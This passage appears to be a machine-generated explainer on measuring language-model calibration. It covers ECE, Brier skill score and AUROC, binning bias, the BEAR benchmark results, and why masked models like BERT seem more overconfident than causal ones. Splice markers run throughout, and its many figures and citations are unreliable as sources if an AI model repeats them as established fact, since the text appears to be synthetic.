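This equals 0.25 only when accuracy is 50%. It is 0.16 at 20% or 80% accuracy, and 0.09 at 10% or 90%.

Many of the models in the BEAR comparison are right less than a quarter of the time, so a constant confidence equal to their accuracy would score much better than a constant confidence of 0.5. The smallest OPT model, with about 16% accuracy, has a Brier score of 0.241 with base confidence. That is slightly better than the 0.25 it would get from a constant confidence of 0.5, but much worse than the 0.13 it would get from a constant confidence of 0.16.

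The Brier skill score builds the comparison in:

$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\text{BS}}{a(1-a)} = \frac{\text{resolution} - \text{reliability}}{\text{uncertainty}}$$

A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the constant, and a negative score is worse than the constant. In the invented test, the original confidences score 1 − 0.305/0.25 = −0.22, and the corrected ones score 0.04. The small OPT model scores about −0.8.

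Raw Brier scores are also hard to compare between models because the baseline depends on accuracy. A score of 0.13 would be very good for a model with 62% accuracy, whose baseline is 0.23, but for the small OPT model it would only match the score from a constant confidence. Comparing models of similar accuracy avoids most of this problem.

Confidences can contain information even when the skill score is negative. In the invented test, the score is negative because the penalty for poor calibration (0.065) is larger than the gain from resolution (0.01). Correcting the calibration removes the penalty without reducing the gain.

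### Measuring discrimination separately

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means the confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

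The invented test has 50 right and 50 wrong answers, which make 2,500 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 900 pairs (30 right answers at 0.9, each paired with 30 wrong ones at 0.6), the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 400, and the two are equal in 1,200. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (900 + 600)/2,500 = 0.60.

| Confidences given to the same 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | Skill score | AUROC |
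|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (original) | 0.25 | 0.305 | −0.22 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 for every answer | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 (corrected) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.60 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it does not measure calibration. Correcting the confidences from 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.6 and 0.4 leaves it unchanged. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider AUROC harder to interpret than calibration and less useful in deployment. Which is more useful depends on the application. A program that passes doubtful answers to a person needs only confidences that rank answers well and a cut-off, which its developers can choose from test data. In the invented test, keeping only the answers at 0.9 would raise accuracy from 50% to 60% but discard half the answers. A user who wants to know the chance that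 a particular answer is right needs calibrated confidences.

### Why binned estimates go wrong

In the invented test, the model used only two confidence values, so the bins were obvious. Real confidences take thousands of values, so the researcher has to decide which ones to pool, and the result depends partly on that decision.

Overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin can cancel. Nixon and colleagues construct an extreme case with 1,000 answers. The model gives 450 of them a confidence of 0.52, and all are wrong. It gives the other 550 a confidence of 0.58, and all are right. With ten equal-width bins, all the answers fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, where the average confidence is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55, so the ECE is 0.003. With a separate bin for each confidence value, the ECE would be about 0.47. With two bins of 500 answers each, the ACE would be about 0.42, which is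 still most of the error.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it. They also tested the effect on an image classifier they had already recalibrated, using 25,000 test images and bins with equal numbers of images. The measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with more bins. So equal-count bins do not prevent cancellation, although they work well in Nixon and colleagues' example.

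With limited data, ECE can instead overstate miscalibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 25 answers at a confidence of 0.8. On average 20 will be right, but in any one test the number might easily be 18 or 22, and ECE counts either result as an error of 0.08. ECE uses absolute values, so a surplus in one bin can't cancel a shortage in another. A perfectly calibrated model therefore almost always has an ECE above zero, and the excess grows when each bin holds fewer answers. If a perfectly calibrated model gave 50 answers at 0.9 and 50 at 0.6, as in the invented test, its ECE would still average about 0.04.

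Roelofs and colleagues studied both problems in simulations, where they could set the true calibration error. They fitted the simulated confidences to ten real image classifiers. Binned ECE overestimated the true error in some settings and underestimated it in others. The upward bias was worst for models close to perfect calibration, which makes it hard to tell whether a well-calibrated model has any real calibration error. In a further simulation, they needed more than 10,000 answers to detect a true error of 2 percentage points. With fewer than 500, they could reliably detect only errors above 10 points.

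Kissling and colleagues sort the answers to BEAR's 7,731 facts into 20 bins of about 387 each. With bins of that size, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an ACE of up to about 0.02. The lowest error they report is 0.024, so it may be mostly noise. The errors of 0.2 to 0.5 that they find for many models are far too large to be due to chance. Their results on the one-to-one relations need more care, because these relations contain only 840 facts. Each of 20 bins would hold 42 answers, and chance could account for an ACE of about 0.06.

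A tiny change in a model's confidence can also cause a large change in its ECE, and more data does not fix this. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 0.5 confidence and half are right, so its ECE is 0. If its confidence rises to 0.501 on each right answer and falls to 0.499 on each wrong one, and the two values fall in different bins, the ECE jumps to about 0.5. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives a full mathematical account of where such jumps occur.

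### Better estimates

The simplest remedy is to use equal-count bins. Nixon and colleagues ranked eight methods of recalibrating an image classifier and checked how well the rankings agreed when the number of bins varied between 10 and 50. The average rank correlation was 0.59 with equal-count bins and 0.37 with equal-width bins, where 1 means identical rankings. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins reduced the bias of every binned measure they tested. The advantage was smaller when the confidences were less bunched, so it may be smaller for models whose confidences on BEAR are widely spread.

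Another remedy is to estimate the noise and subtract it. Kumar and colleagues analysed a formula of this kind from meteorology, which applies to the squared calibration error:

$$\sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\left[(\text{conf}_g - \text{acc}_g)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}_g(1-\text{acc}_g)}{n_g - 1}\right]$$

The subtracted fraction estimates the squared gap that chance alone would produce in a group of that size. In the invented test, it is 0.24/49, or about 0.005, for both groups, so the reliability term falls from 0.065 to 0.060. Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of answers needed for this estimate grows with the square root of the number of bins, while the number needed for the uncorrected estimate grows in proportion to the number of bins. They also propose a similar correction for ECE. It worked well in their experiments but has no such proof.

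Roelofs and colleagues use the data to set the number of bins, starting with two equal-count bins and adding more as long as accuracy does not fall from one bin to the next. In simulations fitted to real classifiers, the method's average bias was about 30% smaller than that of the noise-corrected estimate, though the noise-corrected estimate did better for perfectly calibrated models. Researchers often use a calibration measure to choose between ways of correcting a model. The new method identified the best correction for seven of ten classifiers, compared with three for ordinary ECE. It assumes that a model's true accuracy never falls as its confidence rises, which is reasonable for a classifier trained on the task but riskier for a language model not trained to choose from a list of answers.

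Smooth ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran developed, does without bins. At each confidence level $t$ it takes a weighted sum of the differences between outcome and confidence, in which answers with confidences near $t$ count most:

$$\text{smECE} = \int_0^1 \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K_\sigma(t, c_i)\,(y_i - c_i)\right| dt$$

The weights $K_\sigma$ follow a bell curve of width $\sigma$, which the method folds back at 0 and 1 so that no weight falls outside the scale. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the method sets the width equal to the resulting error, so the user does not have to choose it, and a badly calibrated model gets more smoothing than a well-calibrated one. Small changes in confidence now have small effects. In the example with 0.499 and 0.501, smooth ECE rises from 0 to only about 0.02. The software that Błasiok and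 Nakkiran released also computes an interval by bootstrapping, or repeating the calculation on many random resamples of the answers.

These methods all estimate calibration error more accurately, but none of them measures discrimination. In Chidambaram and Ge's experiment, the constant confidence had an error of 0.002 on ordinary ECE, ACE and smooth ECE. Most of the evidence for the methods comes from image classifiers, often tested on tens of thousands of images, whereas sets of facts are usually smaller.

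### What a careful report contains

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, although the report on the older GPT-4 did include them. They regard the sample as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. They propose reporting a calibration score with every benchmark result. This would often take little extra work, since most benchmarks already supply a confidence and a correctness judgment for each answer. But ECE alone would be easy to game because, as they note, predicting the overall accuracy every time pushes ECE toward zero.

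Some language-model studies report more than one metric. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) uses ECE with ten bins, smooth ECE, the Brier score and AUROC. Kissling and colleagues report accuracy, ACE, the number and type of bins, and the Brier score. Their main comparison lacks intervals and AUROC, and readers must calculate the fair baseline from the accuracies.

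Readers need the number of answers to judge how noisy the scores are, and the number and type of bins to reproduce the ECE. A confidence interval shows whether a difference between two models could be due to chance. On a probe like BEAR, it is safer to compute the interval by resampling whole relations rather than single facts, because facts in a relation share a template and their errors are unlikely to be independent. Accuracy gives the baseline for the Brier score, and AUROC measures discrimination.

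In the invented test, the model gave 100 answers with an accuracy of 50% and an average confidence of 75%, so it was overconfident by 25 percentage points (95% interval roughly 15 to 35). Its ECE was 0.25, with one bin for each of the two confidence values. Its Brier score was 0.305, against a baseline of 0.25, and its AUROC was 0.60.

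## How overconfident are the models that have been tested?

The smaller BERT model (bert-base-cased) gives the right answer for 18% of the facts in BEAR. Kissling and colleagues measured its calibration error at 0.454 with base confidence. If the model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence is about 64%. Most of the other models they tested are also overconfident, though by very different amounts.

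### The models and their errors

Kissling and colleagues first published results for 16 models in January 2026. Their October revision covers 21 causal and 8 masked models with 109 million to 12 billion parameters. The causal models range from older families, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 and Meta's OPT, to newer ones, such as Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The masked models are BERT, RoBERTa, the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa and ModernBERT, a recent redesign of BERT.

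All of them answer the same BEAR questions, and the researchers count an ACE of 0.1 or less as good calibration. These are the results for five of the models with base confidence:

| Model | Kind | Parameters | Accuracy | ACE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| opt-125m | Causal | 125 million | 15.6% | 0.299 | 46% |
| opt-1.3b | Causal | 1.3 billion | 31.0% | 0.21 | 52% |
| opt-6.7b | Causal | 6.7 billion | 42.8% | 0.154 | 58% |
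| gemma-7b | Causal | 7 billion | 62.4% | 0.077 | 70% |
| bert-base-cased | Masked | 109 million | 18.1% | 0.454 | 64% |

The last column is accuracy plus ACE. It is exact if a model is overconfident in every bin, and too high otherwise.

BERT's implied confidence is close to that of gemma-7b, which gets more than three times as many facts right. The smallest OPT model is slightly less accurate than BERT, but its implied confidence is 18 points lower. Of the sixteen models in the January version, only gemma-7b had an ACE of 0.1 or less on every confidence score the researchers tried.

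The choice of confidence score also changes how overconfident a model appears. Across the ten causal models in the January version, the average ACE was 0.213 with base confidence and 0.107 with margin confidence.

### Most small models do worse than a constant

Most of the models that Kissling and colleagues tested have a Brier score below 0.25, the score for always giving 50% confidence. They compare less favourably with a fairer baseline, a constant confidence equal to each model's own accuracy. For gemma-7b, that baseline would score about 0.235, while the model's base confidence scores 0.133. This gives a skill score of 0.43, so the model's confidence must separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

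The base confidence of bert-base-cased has a Brier score of 0.367. Replacing every confidence score with 0.18 would lower it to about 0.148.

Margin confidence helps, but usually not enough. The table below makes the same comparison for ten of the smaller models, with the GPT-2 figures from the January version:

| Model | Kind | Accuracy | Brier score (margin) | Score of the constant | Skill score |
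|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt2 | Causal | 12.8% | 0.181 | 0.112 | −0.62 |
| gpt2-medium | Causal | 18.4% | 0.179 | 0.150 | −0.19 |
| gpt2-large | Causal | 21.5% | 0.163 | 0.169 | 0.03 |
| opt-125m | Causal | 15.6% | 0.186 | 0.132 | −0.41 |
| opt-350m | Causal | 19.0% | 0.177 | 0.154 | −0.15 |
| bert-base-cased | Masked | 18.1% | 0.276 | 0.148 | −0.86 |
| bert-large-cased | Masked | 19.3% | 0.285 | 0.156 | −0.83 |
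| roberta-base | Masked | 16.0% | 0.291 | 0.134 | −1.17 |
| roberta-large | Masked | 21.1% | 0.278 | 0.166 | −0.67 |
| xlm-roberta-large | Masked | 13.5% | 0.359 | 0.117 | −2.07 |

All five causal models in this table score better than 0.25, but only gpt2-large scores slightly better than it would with a constant confidence equal to its own accuracy. The masked models beat neither baseline and score worse than causal models of similar accuracy.

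The skill scores are approximate because the accuracies are averages over five templates per relation, and a single template can give a different result. GPT-2 averages 12.8%, but it scores 15.0% with the first template alone in an example on the website of LM Pub Quiz, the software that runs BEAR. At that accuracy, a Brier score of 0.181 would mean a skill score of −0.42 instead of −0.62. An error of this size would not change the conclusion about the masked models, but gpt2-large's small advantage would disappear if its accuracy were just one point lower.

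### Do larger models judge their confidence better?

In most model families, calibration error falls as the models grow. In the OPT family, it roughly halves between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters. But larger models are also more accurate, and Kissling and colleagues find that ACE tends to be lower where accuracy is higher. This worries them because it suggests that the improvement comes mostly from more correct answers rather than better-calibrated confidence.

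This correlation is partly arithmetic. If an overconfident model's confidence stays the same, each point of added accuracy removes a point of calibration error. The effect is weaker in the OPT models because their confidence also rises. From the smallest to the largest model in the first table, accuracy rises by 27 points and implied confidence by 13, so calibration error shrinks by about 14 points.

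The correlation with accuracy is weakest for margin confidence. Kissling and colleagues take this as a sign that small models can be as aware of the limits of their knowledge as large ones, but the evidence for that is thin. Margin confidence is the probability of a model's first choice minus that of the runner-up. The runner-up's probability is probably larger in less accurate models because they put less probability on their first choice. Subtracting it would then lower confidence most in the least accurate models and weaken the correlation, whether or not their confidence is lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

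The skill score doesn't answer the question either, because its penalty for poor calibration also shrinks when confidence stays fixed and accuracy rises toward it. AUROC is more useful here because it measures only discrimination.

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, measured both properties in eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions. The models answered multiple-choice questions and wrote down a confidence from 0 to 100. Such stated confidence differs from the probabilities used on BEAR, but it allows a comparison of sizes within a family. These are the smallest and largest models of each family on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions:

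| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 26.4% | 0.546 | 0.531 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 75.8% | 0.164 | 0.538 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.516 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 |

The largest Gemma 3 model has a tenth of the calibration error of the smallest, but its confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both AUROC values are close to the 0.5 expected by chance. According to Shen, the error falls because larger models are right more often but state about the same confidence as smaller ones, so their accuracy is closer to their confidence. The median stated confidence is between 0.80 and 1.00 on each test at every size. Qwen2.5 is a partial exception, since its AUROC rises with size.

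The trend is not perfectly smooth. The Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters was more accurate on ARC-Challenge than the one with 1.5 billion (75.0% versus 66.5%), but its ECE was also slightly higher (0.229 versus 0.210), which can happen when confidence rises faster than accuracy.

Another way of asking for confidence gives higher AUROC values, but larger models do not clearly do better. In *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026), five models answered questions and then judged their own answers. In the simplest version, the model chooses between two options, and its confidence is the probability it gives to the option that its answer is correct. On medical exam questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right 42% of the time and Ministral-3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, 20% of the time, but their AUROC values were almost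 the same, at 0.64 and 0.65. On a broader set of academic questions, the small model's AUROC was slightly higher, at 0.67 against 0.62.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-4.1 was clearly better, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.57. Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that this kind of confidence is about equally informative at every model size, but they used only the best of nine scoring methods for each model and dataset. The five models also come from different families, so they differ in more than size. Still, the results show that one model can be much more accurate than another without its confidence being better at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

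### Are newer models better calibrated?

In the comparison by Kissling and colleagues, the original Gemma models are base models, which have only learned to predict text, while the Gemma 3 models have also been trained to follow instructions. A difference in calibration between them could therefore come from the newer generation, the instruction training or both.

*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of fifteen models, including the original Gemma, and found that tuning made calibration significantly worse. Comparing an untuned Gemma with a tuned Gemma 3 could therefore hide improvements in calibration between the generations. A fair test would compare base versions of both at similar sizes.

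The BEAR results do allow a cleaner comparison, between opt-6.7b from 2022 and gemma-7b from 2024, which are both base models of nearly the same size. Gemma-7b has half the calibration error (0.077 against 0.154). It also answers 62% of the questions correctly, compared with 43% for opt-6.7b, while its implied confidence is 12 points higher. Accuracy has again grown faster than confidence. The two models have different developers and training data, so it is hard to say what caused the improvement.

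Among much larger models, newer ones are not always better. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked fifteen leading commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability for each answer. The questions include spatial puzzles, long calculations and some that a model can hardly answer without guessing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered the full set three times.

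Within each generation, the larger models had lower (better) Brier scores. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the models from Google's previous generation. A score of 0.367 is bad at any accuracy, because the fair baseline is never above 0.25. Five of the fifteen models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options with a confidence of 0.25.

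The ranking partly reflects accuracy, as a comparison with a person shows. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also tested one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. The volunteer got 70.5% right and had a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which got 82.7% right. But the volunteer's skill score is about 0.50 and the model's about 0.28. The model made up for less informative confidence by knowing more answers. (With only one volunteer, this is no basis for a general claim about people.)

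### Discarding the least confident answers

Even overconfident scores can be useful for selective prediction, in which a program keeps only the answers whose scores exceed a chosen threshold. For gemma-7b, Kissling and colleagues raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points while discarding fewer than 30% of the answers.

Suppose the program discards 30 of every 100 answers. About 62 of the 100 are right. Of the 70 it keeps, about 77%, or 54, are right. The program therefore discards about 8 right answers and 22 wrong ones, which is more than half of all the errors.

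The January version gave a more striking figure for gemma-7b, a gain of 8 points in accuracy from discarding only 10% of the answers. The revised figure is more plausible, because if accuracy started at 62.4%, it could rise by at most 6.9 points, to 69.3%, even if every discarded answer were wrong.

Stated confidence gave a weaker result in Shen's experiments. A model could answer on its own only if a test on 200 questions showed, with 95% confidence, that its error rate on the answers it kept would stay below 20%. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set passed. In two of them, Qwen2.5 models answered the science questions accurately enough to keep almost all their answers. In the third, the largest Qwen2.5 model had to give up more than half of the TruthfulQA questions, and its error rate fell only from 21.5% to 14.2%. No combination passed when the limit was 10%.

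### How far the BEAR results reach

The largest model in the study by Kissling and colleagues has 12 billion parameters, and all the models are open, so researchers can download them and read their token probabilities. The leading commercial models are much larger, and evidence about them comes mostly from stated or sampled confidence. The ConfidenceBench results suggest that severe overconfidence also occurs among commercial models, but they do not show what token probabilities those models would assign on BEAR.

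The error values are also specific to one dataset and one format. On the test with four options per question, the ten causal models from the January version had an average ACE of 0.475 with base confidence, more than twice their average on BEAR. So gemma-7b's ACE of 0.077 applies to BEAR's lists of answers, not to the model in general.

BEAR is in English and leaves out any subject or answer without an English label in Wikidata, which may put XLM-RoBERTa at a disadvantage. Wiland and colleagues suspect that its accuracy is low partly because it was trained on many languages but tested on names that matter mainly to English speakers. The same mismatch may partly explain its very poor skill score.

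Calibration can also look better in a language where a model is weaker. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, tested this with 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. Their confidence score compares a statement's probability after an introduction that calls it factual with its probability after one that calls it non-factual. ECE was 0.158 in English and only 0.060 in Hindi. But the Hindi scores did little to distinguish true statements from false ones, with an AUROC of 0.58 compared with 0.78 in English. The Brier score in Hindi was 0.248, almost exactly what a constant confidence of 0.5 would get.

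Srey and colleagues give a standard error with each result, about 0.01 for both of these ECE values, so the difference between the two languages is much larger than the measurement error. Kissling and colleagues report no intervals, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between bert-base-cased (0.454) and opt-125m (0.299). Small gaps are harder to interpret because wording alone can shift the results. When Wiland and colleagues ran BEAR with three different templates per relation, the typical variation in a model's accuracy was between 0.2 and 1.3 percentage points. The two BERT models' Brier scores with margin confidence differ by only 0.009, which is too little to show that the larger model is worse.

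## Why are masked models more overconfident than causal ones?

Masked models are usually about 20 percentage points more confident than causal models that answer about the same share of BEAR's questions correctly. Kissling and colleagues attribute this to the fact that masked models don't provide a true sentence probability, so researchers have to use pseudo log-likelihood instead. A short calculation shows that pseudo log-likelihood does inflate confidence. But BERT is also overconfident on a test that doesn't use it, so there must be at least one other cause.

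### Pairs with the same accuracy

Calibration error tends to fall as accuracy rises, so a fair comparison needs models that are about equally accurate. Kissling and colleagues matched pairs whose accuracies on BEAR differ by less than one percentage point. These are the five pairs in the January version, with the causal model's figure first in each cell:

| Causal / masked model | Accuracy | ACE (base) | Brier score (margin) | Brier score (five wordings) |
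|---|---|---|---|---|
| opt-125m / roberta-base | 15.6% / 16.0% | 0.299 / 0.482 | 0.186 / 0.291 | 0.130 / 0.162 |
| gpt2-medium / bert-base-cased | 18.4% / 18.1% | 0.249 / 0.454 | 0.179 / 0.276 | 0.110 / 0.205 |
| gpt2-large / roberta-large | 21.5% / 21.1% | 0.236 / 0.441 | 0.163 / 0.278 | 0.116 / 0.158 |
| opt-350m / bert-large-cased | 19.0% / 19.3% | 0.265 / 0.452 | 0.177 / 0.285 | 0.127 / 0.196 |
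| gpt2 / xlm-roberta-large | 12.8% / 13.5% | 0.295 / 0.559 | 0.181 / 0.359 | 0.117 / 0.224 |

For the last column, the model answers five wordings of each question. The method picks one of its answers and averages that answer's base confidence across the five wordings, counting zero wherever the model gave a different answer.

The masked model does worse in every comparison. Size does not explain this, since opt-125m and roberta-base are the same size and xlm-roberta-large has four times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2.

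With five wordings the gap is smaller, especially for the two RoBERTa models, where it shrinks to 0.03 and 0.04. In Kissling and colleagues' table, three masked models have a Brier score of 0.2 or lower with five wordings, although the researchers write that no masked model does with either kind of confidence. The last column is also a less even comparison, because the researchers matched the models on their average accuracy over the wordings, and the answers that the method picks may be right more or less often than that average.

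A masked model might also do worse because it was trained on different texts. To reduce this risk, the January version repeats the comparison within one subject area per pair, choosing the area where the two accuracies are closest. The causal model still had the better Brier score in all five pairs, but the gap changed a lot. With margin confidence, it fell from 0.108 to 0.049 for opt-350m and bert-large-cased on 1,350 facts about films. For opt-125m and roberta-base, it rose from 0.105 to 0.170 on 1,623 facts about the arts. This is a weak control for training data, because two models trained on quite different texts about films can be equally accurate about them.

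The October revision adds two newer models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and ModernBERT-large. These also come from different developers, who used different data and training methods, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of masked training.

### How pseudo log-likelihood inflates confidence

Kissling and colleagues say they believe the missing sentence probability is the main reason for the gap, but they do not show how it would raise confidence. The simplest mechanism is the double counting already described. Reduce a statement to two words, a subject $s$ and an answer $a$, and suppose a masked model has learned the true probabilities of each word given the other. The pseudo log-likelihood is then

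$$\log P(a \mid s) + \log P(s \mid a)$$

A causal model that reads the subject first would have $\log P(s)$ as its other term, which is the same for every candidate answer. The masked model's other term depends on the answer. By Bayes' rule, $P(s \mid a) = P(a \mid s)\,P(s)/P(a)$, so the sum equals

$$2\log P(a \mid s) + \log P(s) - \log P(a)$$

The middle term is the same for every candidate and cancels in the softmax. If the candidates are equally common in text, the last term cancels too. Each candidate's probability $p_i = P(a_i \mid s)$, taken over the candidates on the list, then turns into

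$$\frac{p_i^2}{\sum_j p_j^2}$$

Suppose there are two equally common answers, with true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The softmax gives the likelier one

$$\frac{0.49}{0.49 + 0.09} \approx 0.84$$

The model would be 84% confident but right only 70% of the time. It would still choose the same answer, because squaring doesn't change the order of the candidates. This fits the results on BEAR, where masked models choose answers about as well as causal models of similar size but are much more confident.

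Squaring never adds more than about 0.15 to a candidate's probability when there are two candidates, but it can add far more on longer lists. If one of 23 candidates has a true probability of 0.3 and the others share the rest equally, squaring raises confidence in it to 0.80. That confidence would be lower if one of the other candidates held most of the remaining probability. For the four capitals in the earlier example, squaring would raise Kampala's probability from 0.65 to 0.85, so double counting could produce a gap of 20 points.

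When some answers are more common than others, pseudo log-likelihood counts only the evidence from the subject twice. The true odds between two answers are their odds before the subject is known, multiplied by a factor for that evidence, and pseudo log-likelihood squares only this factor. If the subject provides no evidence, an answer that is right 70% of the time keeps a probability of 0.7.

Real statements have more than two words, so the evidence may count more or less than twice. In "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", the model also predicts "capital", which may be easier with the right city than with a wrong one, and the same evidence would then count again. A subject of several words makes the evidence count less. "Gary" can be predicted almost entirely from "Trent Jr.", so the answer to where he studied has little influence on the score for that word.

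Statisticians face a similar problem with composite likelihoods, which multiply the probabilities of separate parts of the data when the probability of the whole is unknown or too hard to compute. Pseudo log-likelihood is the logarithm of such a product. *Bayesian Inference from Composite Likelihoods, with an Application to Spatial Extremes* (2009) explains that the most probable estimate approaches the one from the full likelihood as the data grow. The spread around it can still be quite wrong, because the method treats dependent parts as independent. *Calibrated Bayesian inference for random fields on large irregular domains* (2025) reports that the spread tends to be too small, so the estimates look more certain than they are. Both papers are about estimating the parameters of statistical models, not ranking sentences, but the error is of the same kind.

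One standard correction is to multiply the log-likelihood by a constant, which *Adjusted composite likelihood for robust Bayesian meta-analysis* (2021) calls the magnitude method. In the example with two answers, a constant of one half turns 0.84 back into 0.7. This is equivalent to temperature scaling with a temperature of 2, so fitting a temperature to each model in a matched pair would be an easy way to test whether double counting explains the gap. If it does, the masked model should need a temperature about twice as high as the causal model's.

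A more direct test is to score only the answer's tokens, which removes the second term. Kissling and colleagues tried this when choosing a scoring method, but they do not discuss what it implies for the gap between masked and causal models.

### Predictions that contradict each other

Double counting affects even a perfect masked model. Real masked models' predictions for different gaps can also be inconsistent with each other. *CONTESTS* (2024) gives an example from a language of two-word sentences, where each word is either "yes" or "no". Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 in second place, and 0.9 in first place when the second word is "yes". The sentence "yes yes" then has a probability of 0.81. If the model also gives "yes" a probability of 0.1 in first place, and 0.1 in second place when the first word is "yes", those predictions give the same sentence a probability of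 0.01.

Such contradictions are possible because a masked model makes more predictions than are needed to determine the sentence probabilities, as *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023) shows. The yes-or-no language has four sentences whose probabilities add up to one, so three numbers determine them all. A causal model gives three, one for the first word and one for the second word after each possible first word. A masked model gives four, one for each word given each value of the other. For a seven-token sentence from a large vocabulary, a masked model that fills one gap at a time gives about seven times as many numbers as necessary.

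*CONTESTS* points out that a masked model which simply counted word sequences would be consistent, because all its probabilities would come from the same counts. A neural network has no such guarantee, so its predictions can contradict each other. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (2023) describes ways to build a single distribution over two tokens from a masked model's predictions, even when they are contradictory. The repaired predictions sometimes fit real text better than the originals, so the contradictions do some harm. But there is no obvious reason why they should raise confidence rather than lower it, whereas double counting inflates whatever evidence the subject provides. If the lack of a sentence probability causes the overconfidence, it more likely does so through double counting than through contradictions.

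### BERT is overconfident on a single gap too

For masked models, Zhao and colleagues read confidence from a single gap, which avoids double counting. Their dataset, MyriadLAMA, contains 34,048 facts from the same 41 Wikidata relations as LAMA. To produce 100 templates for each relation, they wrote five by hand, had GPT-4 paraphrase each one 19 times, and checked the results. Adding other names for the subjects gave about 6.5 million prompts. The dataset also accepts several correct answers, such as "UK" and "Britain" for John Lennon's birthplace, so it should count fewer correct answers as wrong.

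Zhao and colleagues report signed errors. The two Llama models in the table are base models:

| Model | Kind | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Masked | 11.0% | +0.215 |
| BERT-large | Masked | 11.0% | +0.205 |
| BERT-large, whole-word masking | Masked | 13.6% | +0.100 |
| ALBERT (223 million parameters) | Masked | 9.7% | +0.055 |
| Llama 2 7B, four examples | Causal | 66.2% | −0.093 |
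| Llama 3 8B, no examples | Causal | 34.3% | −0.133 |
| Llama 3 8B, four examples | Causal | 72.7% | −0.058 |

Double counting cannot be the whole cause, because BERT is overconfident by about 0.2 even when its scores contain no double counting. BERT-base's calibration error on BEAR is about twice as large, at 0.454, but the difference can't be attributed to double counting alone. BEAR also uses different facts and templates, and it restricts the model to a list of candidates, which changes its confidence.

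Masked models vary in how overconfident they are, and the details of their training seem to matter a great deal. The two large BERT models both have 336 million parameters and learned from the same books and Wikipedia articles, but they were trained with different kinds of masking. Ordinary BERT training hides single tokens, so the model may have to restore "To" while it still sees the "go" of "Togo". Whole-word masking hides all the pieces of a word together. It halved the overconfidence, mostly because average confidence fell by about 8 percentage points, while accuracy rose by less than 3. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the harder task teaches the model to rely more on context. ALBERT, a variant of BERT that shares parameters between its layers, was only slightly overconfident, although it learned from the same amount of text and was less accurate.

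The base Llama models were underconfident. With no examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B is listed at −0.112 in the main results but −0.133 in the full table. The −0.112 may be a copying error, since it matches Llama 2 7B's value in the full table. Either way, causal models are not overconfident under every definition, although all those in the January comparison on BEAR were overconfident with base confidence.

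Part of Llama's underconfidence comes from measuring its confidence as the share of sampled answers that match its main answer. Two long answers that state the same fact in different words don't count as a match, which lowers the measured confidence. But a long answer counts as correct if it contains the right word anywhere, which raises the accuracy. Without examples, only 16% of Llama 3 8B's answers were a single word. With four examples that used the same template as the question, 92% of the answers were a single word, and the underconfidence shrank but did not disappear. Llama 2 7B was still underconfident by 0.093 with these examples, although 93% of its answers were a single word.

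Neither study compares the two kinds of training on equal terms, so these figures don't show that causal training makes models cautious. Llama 3 8B has about 24 times as many parameters as BERT-large and was three to seven times as accurate. The matched pairs on BEAR are equally accurate, but researchers score the masked model with an inflated measure.

### Other possible causes

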